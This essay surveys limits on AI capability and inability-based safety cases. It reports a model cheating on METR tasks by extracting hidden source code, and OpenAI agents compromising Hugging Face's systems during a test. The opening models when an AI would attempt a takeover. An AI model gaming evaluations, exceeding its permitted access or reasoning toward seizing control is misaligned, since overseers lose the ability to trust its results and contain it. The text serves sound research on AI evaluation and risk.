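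Suppose the AI gets a value of 1 if its desire is satisfied and 0 if it isn't. Let r be the probability that the developers keep their side of the arrangement, and p the probability that the AI could take control and then satisfy the desire itself. The AI prefers the arrangement when r is greater than p. If the developers are 99% reliable and a takeover would work 90% of the time, the AI has no reason to attempt one. If a takeover would work 99.9% of the time, the AI has a reason to attempt it, for the same reason that the AI with the pink car preferred a 0.9999 chance to a 0.999 chance. Developers can raise r by being trustworthy, but p depends on the AI's abilities and on how well people have secured their systems.

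The arrangement also requires that the AI's desire be easy to satisfy, as a desire for a high score on this task would be. An AI that wanted the highest possible scores on every task forever, with complete certainty, would not meet this requirement, but it might behave identically during training to one that did.

The same difficulty affects every design that limits a system's desires. A designer can write a bounded utility function into a mathematical model, but developers of neural networks can only reward behaviour and hope that the system learns the intended goal. As Turner and Tadepalli note, rewards change the network without ensuring that it will pursue reward in new situations. A network trained on a reward with a maximum might learn a goal without one. Developers would need to find out which kind of goal it had learned before it became capable enough for the difference to matter.

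## Arguments that intelligence has a natural ceiling

Every cap described so far needs someone to build it in and keep it there. A natural ceiling would hold for every developer, including careless ones, without enforcement. If it were low enough, it would also give people who expect superintelligence an independent reason to change their minds. Some proposed ceilings certainly exist but are very far above human ability, while others are close to human ability but apply only to particular tasks.

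### Physics

The ceiling that is hardest to dispute comes from quantum mechanics, which limits how quickly any object can change from one distinguishable state to another. The maximum rate is proportional to the object's energy. Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, worked out what this allows a computer with a mass of one kilogram. If m is the mass, c the speed of light and ħ the reduced Planck constant, the greatest possible number of operations per second is

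2mc² / πħ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰.

To reach this rate, the computer would have to devote the energy of its entire mass to computing, at a temperature of about a billion degrees. Lloyd writes that it would look like "a small piece of the Big Bang".

Estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain differ by many orders of magnitude, but a common middle figure is 10¹⁵ operations a second. Lloyd's limit is about 5 × 10³⁵ times that figure. Even if the figure were a billion times too low, the limit would still be about 5 × 10²⁶ times what is needed to match a brain.

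Heat sets a tighter limit on conventional computers. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and at that power no machine could erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. This figure is much closer to what the brain does, but it limits only computing per watt, and a data centre that draws a billion watts has 50 million times the brain's power.

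### Problems that are hard for everyone

Some problems seem too hard to solve just by adding computing power. A salesman who has to visit 25 cities and return home can choose between about 3 × 10²³ routes, and each extra city multiplies that number. No known method always finds the shortest route without the work growing explosively as cities are added. Most computer scientists believe none exists, though nobody has proved it.

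A travelling salesman rarely needs the shortest route. Researchers have found a tour of 1.9 million towns around the world that is at most about 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one, so a superintelligence could hardly improve on it.

For some problems, even a good approximation is hard to guarantee. Suppose a host has a long list of conditions, each naming three people, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carl". If the host tosses a coin for each guest, seven conditions in eight will hold on average. The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that no efficient method can guarantee a noticeably better result on every list, even when some guest list would satisfy all the conditions, unless a large class of problems that experts believe to be hard turns out to be easy. This puts the ceiling at the level of a coin toss only for the worst lists that anyone could write. When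 engineers check the designs of computer chips, their programs routinely solve lists with millions of conditions, because those lists have a structure that the programs can exploit.

We can therefore infer little from worst-case hardness results about how close human ability is to the best possible. The results apply equally to people and machines, and where people succeed by using shortcuts, a machine may find better ones. Worst-case hardness matters most in practice when someone has deliberately built a problem with no exploitable structure, as cryptographers try to do.

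### Chaos

Chaos puts a low ceiling on some kinds of prediction. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, they grow about a thousandfold in 20 days. A forecaster who measures today's weather a thousand times more precisely can therefore predict only about 20 days further ahead. Another 20 days would require measurements a million times more precise than the original ones. The true gain is probably smaller, because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones.

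Beyond about ten days, detailed weather simulations are less accurate than the historical averages for that time of year. No amount of intelligence would let anyone predict whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon three years from now. In weather forecasting, the ceiling is close to what people can already do with computers.

However, people cope with unpredictable weather by building roofs, and a capable machine could likewise choose plans that work in any weather. An agent that can keep measuring and correcting also needs to predict only as far as its next correction. An expert pinball player, for example, can't predict the ball's path after a dozen bounces, so she traps it on a flipper and starts again from a position she knows.

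Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, because small pushes have large effects. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers redirected a spacecraft called ISEE-3 to a comet using small thruster firings and repeated passes of the Moon. A spacecraft pulled by the gravity of several bodies moves chaotically, and the engineers used its sensitivity to small pushes to save fuel.

Individual neurons can behave chaotically, though it is unclear how much this affects the behaviour of a whole brain. If the effect is large, no machine could predict exactly what a particular person will do next month, which would make precise, long-term control of that person harder. An advertiser doesn't need such precision, because she can know that an advert will raise sales without knowing which viewers will buy.

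### Whether thinking can replace data

A machine that improved itself might also run out of things to learn from the data it has. Benthall uses this idea to argue against Bostrom's account of an intelligence explosion, in which a system repeatedly uses its growing intelligence to improve itself and soon becomes far more intelligent than people. By Bostrom's equation, growth is exponential if the effort put into improving the system rises in proportion to its intelligence and the difficulty of improving it stays constant. Benthall points out that if difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth approaches a steady rate and there is no explosion.

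To find out whether difficulty would rise, he considers prediction, which is useful for almost any goal. His model is a machine that reasons by Bayes' rule:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) P(H) / P(D).

The machine starts with a prior probability P(H) for each hypothesis and updates it using data D. Benthall lists four ways it could predict better. It could calculate more accurately, but only until the calculation is perfect. It could calculate faster, but only up to the speed of its hardware. It could start with a better prior, but by definition the prior contains whatever the machine has not learned from data, so it has no intelligent way of choosing a better one. Or it could get better data. He finds no upper bound on this, but it requires the machine to interact with the world.

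Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 60% of the time. After seeing ten tosses, a perfect reasoner will identify which kind it is correctly 63% of the time. Thinking longer about the same ten tosses wouldn't raise that figure, but seeing 90 more would raise it to 84%.

When Benthall posted the paper on LessWrong, one reader replied that he had shown only that self-improvement must stop somewhere, which people already accepted. The reader said that the range near human intelligence is what matters, and that a limit far above it has no effect there. Another reader pointed out that to prevent an explosion, the difficulty of improvement would have to rise at least in proportion to intelligence within that range, and that Benthall had given little support for this.

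The second reader also doubted that reasoning is just repeated use of Bayes' rule. If it were, people would differ in intelligence only because of their processing speed and the data they had seen. A large part of intelligence is finding good approximations when memory and time are short, and machines may have a lot of room to improve at that.

A program can sometimes use computing in place of data. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, given only the rules, and then won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. This worked because the rules of Go allow a program to simulate the game perfectly. Biologists have no such simulator for the human body, so a machine may have to wait for a trial to determine whether a new drug works.

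Benthall's argument is therefore strongest for an isolated machine with fixed hardware and no way to collect data. As one of his readers noted, a system with access to the internet would have more data than it could process in any reasonable time. Despite the word "Refuting" in his title, Benthall doesn't claim to have shown that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He calls his argument "not a decisive argument" and concludes that regulators should pay more attention to hardware and data than to algorithms. The steady growth in his alternative model also has no ceiling, so it would eventually take a system past any given level of intelligence, although people would have longer to prepare.

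### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Self-improvement might also slow down because each improvement is harder to find than the last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Such an increase would require fast growth for a very long time. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and would take 20 years even if intelligence doubled every two years. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares such projections with a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite by 2026.

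Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people have already caught the easiest fish. Each inflation-adjusted billion dollars spent on drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

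The usual reply is that smarter machines would also do more research. Suppose the first doubling of a system's ability takes 12 months, and each doubling also doubles its rate of research. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the previous one, the second takes 9 months, the third takes 6.75, and the first ten take just under four years. If each requires 2.5 times as much, the second takes 15 months and the first ten take 33 years. Returns diminish in both cases, so whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on whether research ability grows faster than the difficulty of research. An example from drug development can't show which grows faster in AI.

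Thorstad doesn't treat diminishing returns as decisive, and he notes that some models of an intelligence explosion already include them. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper replying to such criticisms, gives philosophical and empirical reasons to take rapid progress more seriously.

Bottlenecks could stop growth from speeding up even if research ability grew faster than the problems got harder. If a program can make nine-tenths of a process infinitely fast but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Mining, physical experiments, and building chip factories and power stations all take time. Thorstad adds that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so engineers can't keep shrinking them as they did in the past.

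He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best chips increased by a factor of 33 million, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reserves.

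Whether progress is linear depends on the scale, though. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above her opponent should score ten points for every one that he scores, and a player 800 points ahead should score a hundred. Steady gains in rating points are therefore exponential gains in these ratios. Linear gains in ratings were also enough to take chess programs past the human champion in 1997, and the programs kept improving.

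Thorstad says his arguments don't make an intelligence explosion physically impossible, and he grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He argues that growth will be slower, which would give people more time to react and rival systems more time to appear, making it harder for one system to take over the world. Slower growth would matter a great deal for policy, but it could still take AI far above the human level.

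### Room above the human brain

People who expect superintelligence often argue that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were close to the highest possible intelligence. Evolution had to build a brain that could run on the power of a dim light bulb and fit through a birth canal. It had to use neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor switches billions of times a second. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres a second, and signals in optical fibre travel more than a million times faster. Bostrom suggests that humans may be the least intelligent species capable of starting a technological civilisation, since a species that could start one would do so before it evolved further.

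The variation among people is another reason to expect that there is room for greater intelligence. John von Neumann had a brain of roughly ordinary size that ran on ordinary food, yet he was far better at mathematics than most people. One of Benthall's readers imagined an AI as smart as a thousand von Neumanns, using the power of a thousand light bulbs, and expected it could work out how to get more power.

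Even if no machine could think better than the best human researcher, machines could still achieve more together than human researchers can, because they could work faster and be copied. It takes decades to raise and educate a researcher, but a program can be duplicated in minutes. A thousand copies, each working a hundred times as fast as a person, would do 100,000 years of one person's work in a year.

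More thinking doesn't always bring more results. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments, thinking infinitely fast would only halve the project's length. A thousand copies of the same program may also share the same blind spots, so they might explore fewer ideas than a thousand different people.

The comparison with evolution also doesn't show how much better a machine could be at any particular task. An ordinary adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a machine couldn't play it better. Deep Blue's chess ability didn't help it write a letter or run a business. An argument from the size and speed of brains shows that a better thinker is possible, but not that it would have a large advantage in the skills needed to overpower people.

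Another difficulty with inferring greater power from a bigger brain is that people are powerful mostly because of what they learn from others. A person who grew up alone in a forest would have nearly the same brain as an engineer but could not build a radio. One of Benthall's readers suggested that access to other people's discoveries may explain much of the gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees. This argument is less reassuring about language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

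### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) develop this objection in *AI as Normal Technology*. They regard AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which may transform society but can be kept under human control. They distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have far more power than their distant ancestors because they have better knowledge and tools, though their biology has changed little. On this view, the relevant rival to an advanced AI is a society with technology, including its own AI, rather than a lone human brain.

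They also think that people are already close to the best possible performance in many tasks. Some events are partly random, so even an ideal forecaster would sometimes be wrong, and they call this unavoidable part of the error "irreducible error". They therefore predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

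These predictions are valuable because evidence could refute them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that it already has or soon will. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warns that people who adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood that view. By the same reasoning, one impressive system could refute a specific prediction but not their whole view. The guide appeared in September 2025, before the strongest evidence on persuasion and forecasting.

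### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against very good human persuaders. The team came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

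The human persuaders included the top performers in a tournament of more than 1,000 people, canvassers from a fundraising firm, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, and the team paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with the control group, and the further change AI achieved.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
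|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching didn't significantly improve the debaters' results, even though it let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, against an average of 13.9 for AI in the same experiments. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

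This is strong evidence against a ceiling at the level of the best human persuader, at least in written conversation. But the AI's lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human length and speed. The debaters averaged 54 words and 95 seconds per message, while the unrestricted AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. When limited to about 55 words and 92 seconds, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

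AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it gave rather than from better wording. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and restricted AI about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. Because the restriction changed both the length and the speed of messages, the experiment can't show precisely which mattered.

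That finding supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, since human experts may be close to a limit on how persuasive 54 words can be. It also shows that such a limit offers little protection, because a machine whose sentences are no more persuasive than a debater's can still write five times as many and hold thousands of conversations at once.

People's reading speed is a related limit. An adult needs more than a minute to read 294 words, so an AI that replied a thousand times faster would gain nothing within a single conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. Moving opinion by 13 points is impressive, but this was a paid study that held people's attention for a quarter of an hour, and the result is far from control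 over what they think.

The experiments don't quite test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which concerned persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing someone's opinion about a policy needn't harm them. The nearest test was a final experiment in which participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7. Participants could lose at most £1, and many people are glad to help a charity. Getting someone to hand over their savings or a password would be a better test, but researchers could hardly run it in full without acting unethically.

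The canvassers and debaters also worked alone, whereas the prediction was about people working in teams with simple tools. Five or six debaters who divided the work could write as many words as the AI did and might match its results, but a campaign would have to pay all of them to hold only one conversation at a time.

### Forecasting

Forecasting comes closer to testing the other prediction as worded. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes systems that combine an ordinary language model with software that guides it through a long research process. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest with about 50 questions on subjects such as elections and wars, people took the top two places and an AI came third. Luck matters a lot in a contest that short, and Alexander concluded that summer that the best people and the best AI systems were too close to separate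 clearly.

Alexander put the best AI systems at about 31 points in July 2026, and top professionals at 36, on a scale Metaculus uses to compare forecasters. AI had been gaining about 0.9 points a month, and at that rate it would catch up in roughly six months. Parity would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. If AI then levelled off, they would have good evidence that people were near the ceiling, but if it kept climbing, their prediction would fail. Alexander expected the answer to be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

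*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* considers how much better forecasting could get. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, suspects that there is little room for improvement. The study found that these markets, in which people bet on future events, had errors only 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for American football games and 6% smaller for cinema takings. If a crowd with money at stake can barely beat a simple formula, perhaps most of the remaining error is random.

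Alexander replies that sports leagues try to make their games hard to predict, for example by limiting what teams can spend on players, while war and politics have no such rules. He compares forecasts of sports and world events using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The sports markets improved on that by about 0.04, and professional forecasters on Metaculus improved on it by 0.13. People have therefore already removed more than three times as much uncertainty from questions about world events as the sports markets removed from football.

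Alexander guesses at the ceiling by analogy with earlier advances. In chess, programs can now give a top human player an advantage of about 2.4 pawns. If human forecasters were as far below the best possible forecasting as human players are below the best possible chess, the ceiling would be around 85 on his version of the Metaculus scale, where professionals score about 35 and perfect foresight would score about 100. His other analogies give ceilings of 56 and 65. For an event that will happen but that a prediction market puts at 50%, forecasters scoring 56, 65 and 85 would on average give probabilities of 54%, 56% and 62%. Alexander calls these napkin calculations and says he relied partly on AI to do them, so they show only that the ceiling could be well above human ability and still far from perfect foresight.

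A modest edge can be worth a lot to someone who can use it often. A gambler who wins 54% of her even-money bets may well lose money in an evening, but after 1,000 independent bets she has a 99% chance of being ahead. The founder of one forecasting company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. He didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and rivals now had similar systems. His account is unverified, but it illustrates how outside conditions can limit the rewards of a skill before the skill itself reaches a ceiling.

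As with persuasion, much of AI's advantage is in speed and cost. Alexander asked one system whether a project to halve the rate of colds by 2040 would succeed. The system took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%. Another system gave 8.8%, and a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predicting events) gave a range of 5% to 10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. One question can't show that the systems are accurate, but if they match experts on average, a government or company could get forecasts on thousands of decisions that nobody would have paid experts to study.

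### People with tools

Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer to these objections is that people can use the same systems. A campaign that faces an AI persuader can use one of its own, and a professional forecaster can read an AI's research before giving an answer. An AI that outperforms every individual may still have no advantage over a society in which many people use AI.

The protection this gives depends on what the people contribute. A forecaster may know something about local politics that the AI missed, and then the two together could beat either alone. In the persuasion experiments, much of people's disadvantage came from their typing speed, which a debater could have avoided only by letting a machine write most of the words. The more a team gains by leaving the work to its AI, the more its safety depends on whether that AI shares the team's aims.

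## Safety claims based on what a model cannot yet do

A developer can test the model she is about to release even if she can't tell where AI in general will stop improving. If the model fails at every task that a catastrophe would require, she can argue that it is too weak to cause one, whatever later models may do. This is an inability argument, and it relies on a measured limit to the model's capabilities.

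An inability argument can form part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the arguments an AI developer can make into four categories and illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm vouches for the diamond's safety (deference). Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments roughly in that order as AI grows more powerful.

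### From a failed test to a safety claim

The argument starts with a list of unacceptable outcomes, such as terrorists using the model to develop a biological weapon. A red team, a group of people who think like attackers, works out strategies that could lead to each outcome. Testing those strategies directly would be dangerous, so the team designs a harmless substitute task that any system capable of the strategy should be able to do. For example, Clymer and colleagues list a strategy in which a model supports itself on the internet and accumulates money. A model that could do that should be able to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs.

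Testers then try to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. Clymer and colleagues recommend training it further on demonstrations by people who can do the task, because ordinary prompts may not reveal everything it can do. If the model still fails, the developer infers that it can't carry out the strategy either. She can add a margin of safety by showing that the model also fails much easier versions of the task, so that small improvements after release won't make it dangerous.

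The inference is that any model able to do the harm could also do the task, so a model that can't do the task can't do the harm. This fails if some route to the harm doesn't require the task, so the red team has to be about as good as real attackers at finding routes. It also fails if the model could do the task but the testers failed to elicit the ability.

Elicitation has to be very good to support a strong claim. Suppose experts put the chance that a model has a dangerous ability at 10%, and their test misses the ability in one in five models that have it. If the test doesn't find the ability, the chance falls to about 2%. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. If a model with the ability would certainly cause a catastrophe, testing alone could reduce the risk estimate from 10% to 0.1% only if the test missed the ability in no more than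 about one in 110 models that have it.

The argument doesn't beg the question about superintelligence, because the test can come out either way, but it covers only one model for a limited time. Clymer and colleagues tie it to a deployment window, after which evaluators have to reassess the system. Even within the window, users may combine the model with better software, and if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that define it), anyone can train it further. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has extended the argument slightly beyond a single model. It found that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to pose certain risks, and later judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was an increment of that kind.

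A safety margin based on inability lasts only until newer models close it. If a model falls short of a dangerous ability by a factor of eight, and its successors improve by a factor of two every four months, the margin will be gone in a year. Clymer and colleagues therefore rate inability arguments as weak on scalability, although they consider the evidence strong and possible to gather now. They expect that an AI able to do half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would have some dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that developers will rely on inability at first, and later have to argue that a system's dangerous abilities won't lead to unacceptable harm.

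### OpenAI's thresholds for hacking

Companies have written thresholds for dangerous abilities into their rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before the company releases a model that reaches the High level. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

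In November 2025 OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, was below the High threshold but that models would cross it in the near future. Its successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, was also below it. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model the company treated as High.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the decision. OpenAI had studied past hacking incidents that did severe harm and found that each required discovering advanced ways into a system, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It tested each of these skills and regarded passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High, so it could argue that a model that failed any of them was below High. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, was not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. In the test of complete attacks, it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios on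 simulated networks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

After these results, OpenAI could no longer use the inability argument, but they didn't prove that the model had reached High. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence of this but couldn't rule it out, and would apply the safeguards as a precaution. According to Fortune (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits" High, which is more than the tests showed. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The model's *System card* reports that tests couldn't rule out a level of help with biological weapons that called for those safeguards.

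GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating depended on OpenAI's choice of tests. Irregular, a security firm, ran the model through a different set of multi-stage attacks, and the model completed none of them. If OpenAI had used Irregular's scenarios as its own test of complete attacks, the model would have stayed below High. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High rating as "a conservative deployment posture".

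OpenAI's tests could also have made a model look weaker than it was. A model failed a simulated network if it had no success in 16 tries. A model with a 1% chance of success on each try would fail all 16 about 85% of the time, but an attacker who could make 500 independent tries with it would almost certainly succeed at least once. The list of necessary skills also comes from past incidents, and a machine that can cheaply run thousands of attempts at once may not need to be consistent.

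OpenAI also rated its next few models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said that the company could not rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model, Astra. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, about seven months after it first treated a model as High.

This time the company had shown what its model could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs the code of web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously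 unknown flaws.

Experts then set Astra to work on a hardened browser, and it produced a file that broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened it. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary account to full control. One working attack proves that a model can carry out that attack, a possibility that no number of failures can rule out. Whether Astra met the definition of Critical was still partly a matter of judgement, because the definition refers to "many" hardened systems and OpenAI describes only a few.

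OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was safe because it lacked dangerous abilities, so it based its case for release on controls and training. It restricted access to the most advanced hacking abilities, monitored the model's reasoning and actions, and trained it to refuse harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not refuse the other 8.5%, so OpenAI did not rely on refusals alone.

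A model below a company's top threshold can still do damage. Before OpenAI had designated any model as Critical, its top threshold, its agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. An inability argument about the worst outcomes does not rule out lesser ones, and testing a capable enough model can itself cause harm.

### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

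Anthropic distinguishes between models that can help people make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and models that can help them create new kinds (CB-2). Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's safety case therefore needs safeguards against help with known weapons, but it can still argue that the model is unable to help create new ones.

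The same card contains an inability argument about AI research: Anthropic judges that Opus 5 is not close to substituting for the company's own research scientists and engineers. Anthropic also concludes that Opus 5 poses very low risk from misaligned behaviour, because it is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, an earlier model that received the same assessment. Such comparisons are sensible, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new model.

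Anthropic's models have been getting closer to the CB-2 threshold. In its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The threshold had also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older wording focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the newer wording requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, and the new wording is more precise, but a model could greatly help an expert team without being able to replace a world-leading specialist. Readers judging whether a model is still below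 a danger threshold therefore need to know both how the model scored and whether the company has moved the threshold.

Anthropic also placed a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, below CB-2. In an outside review, MCNAIR points out that this finding depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. That work is hard to avoid. A program can mark answers about known weapons against a key, but no key exists for a weapon that nobody has made, so experts have to judge how far the model's ideas would get, and they may disagree.

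### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, and a model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results for Astra. In the Standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. In the Provider Adapter set-up, it uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve its private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

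| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7%.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it turned on the same two features. The official set-up had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its explanation.

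ARC Prize uses the Standard set-up to compare models from different companies because it treats them all alike. Mixing Standard scores with adapter scores can give a misleading picture of progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, set Astra's adapter score of 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard score of 7.8%.

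The higher score is the relevant one for an inability argument, because attackers will use the best set-up they can get. A tester who ran only the Standard version would have found an apparent limit that other software could remove without changing the model. This test used harmless puzzle games, but a test of hacking or biology could mislead in the same way. Developers can guard against this by trying several set-ups, though they can't try those that nobody has invented yet.

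### Counting cheats

Some errors make a model look stronger than it is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The tasks are mostly in programming. METR normally runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to length.

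In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result of the measurement depended heavily on how METR counted attempts to cheat.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
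| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

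METR considers time horizons measured above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In January 2026 it had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or longer. When a model can do most of the longest tasks, too few failures remain to show where its limit is. The estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. One approach suggests that correcting for this could lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

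A model's time horizon in programming also does not set a limit on its horizon in other work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A model can be far from dangerous at one kind of task and close to dangerous at another, so each route to harm needs its own test.

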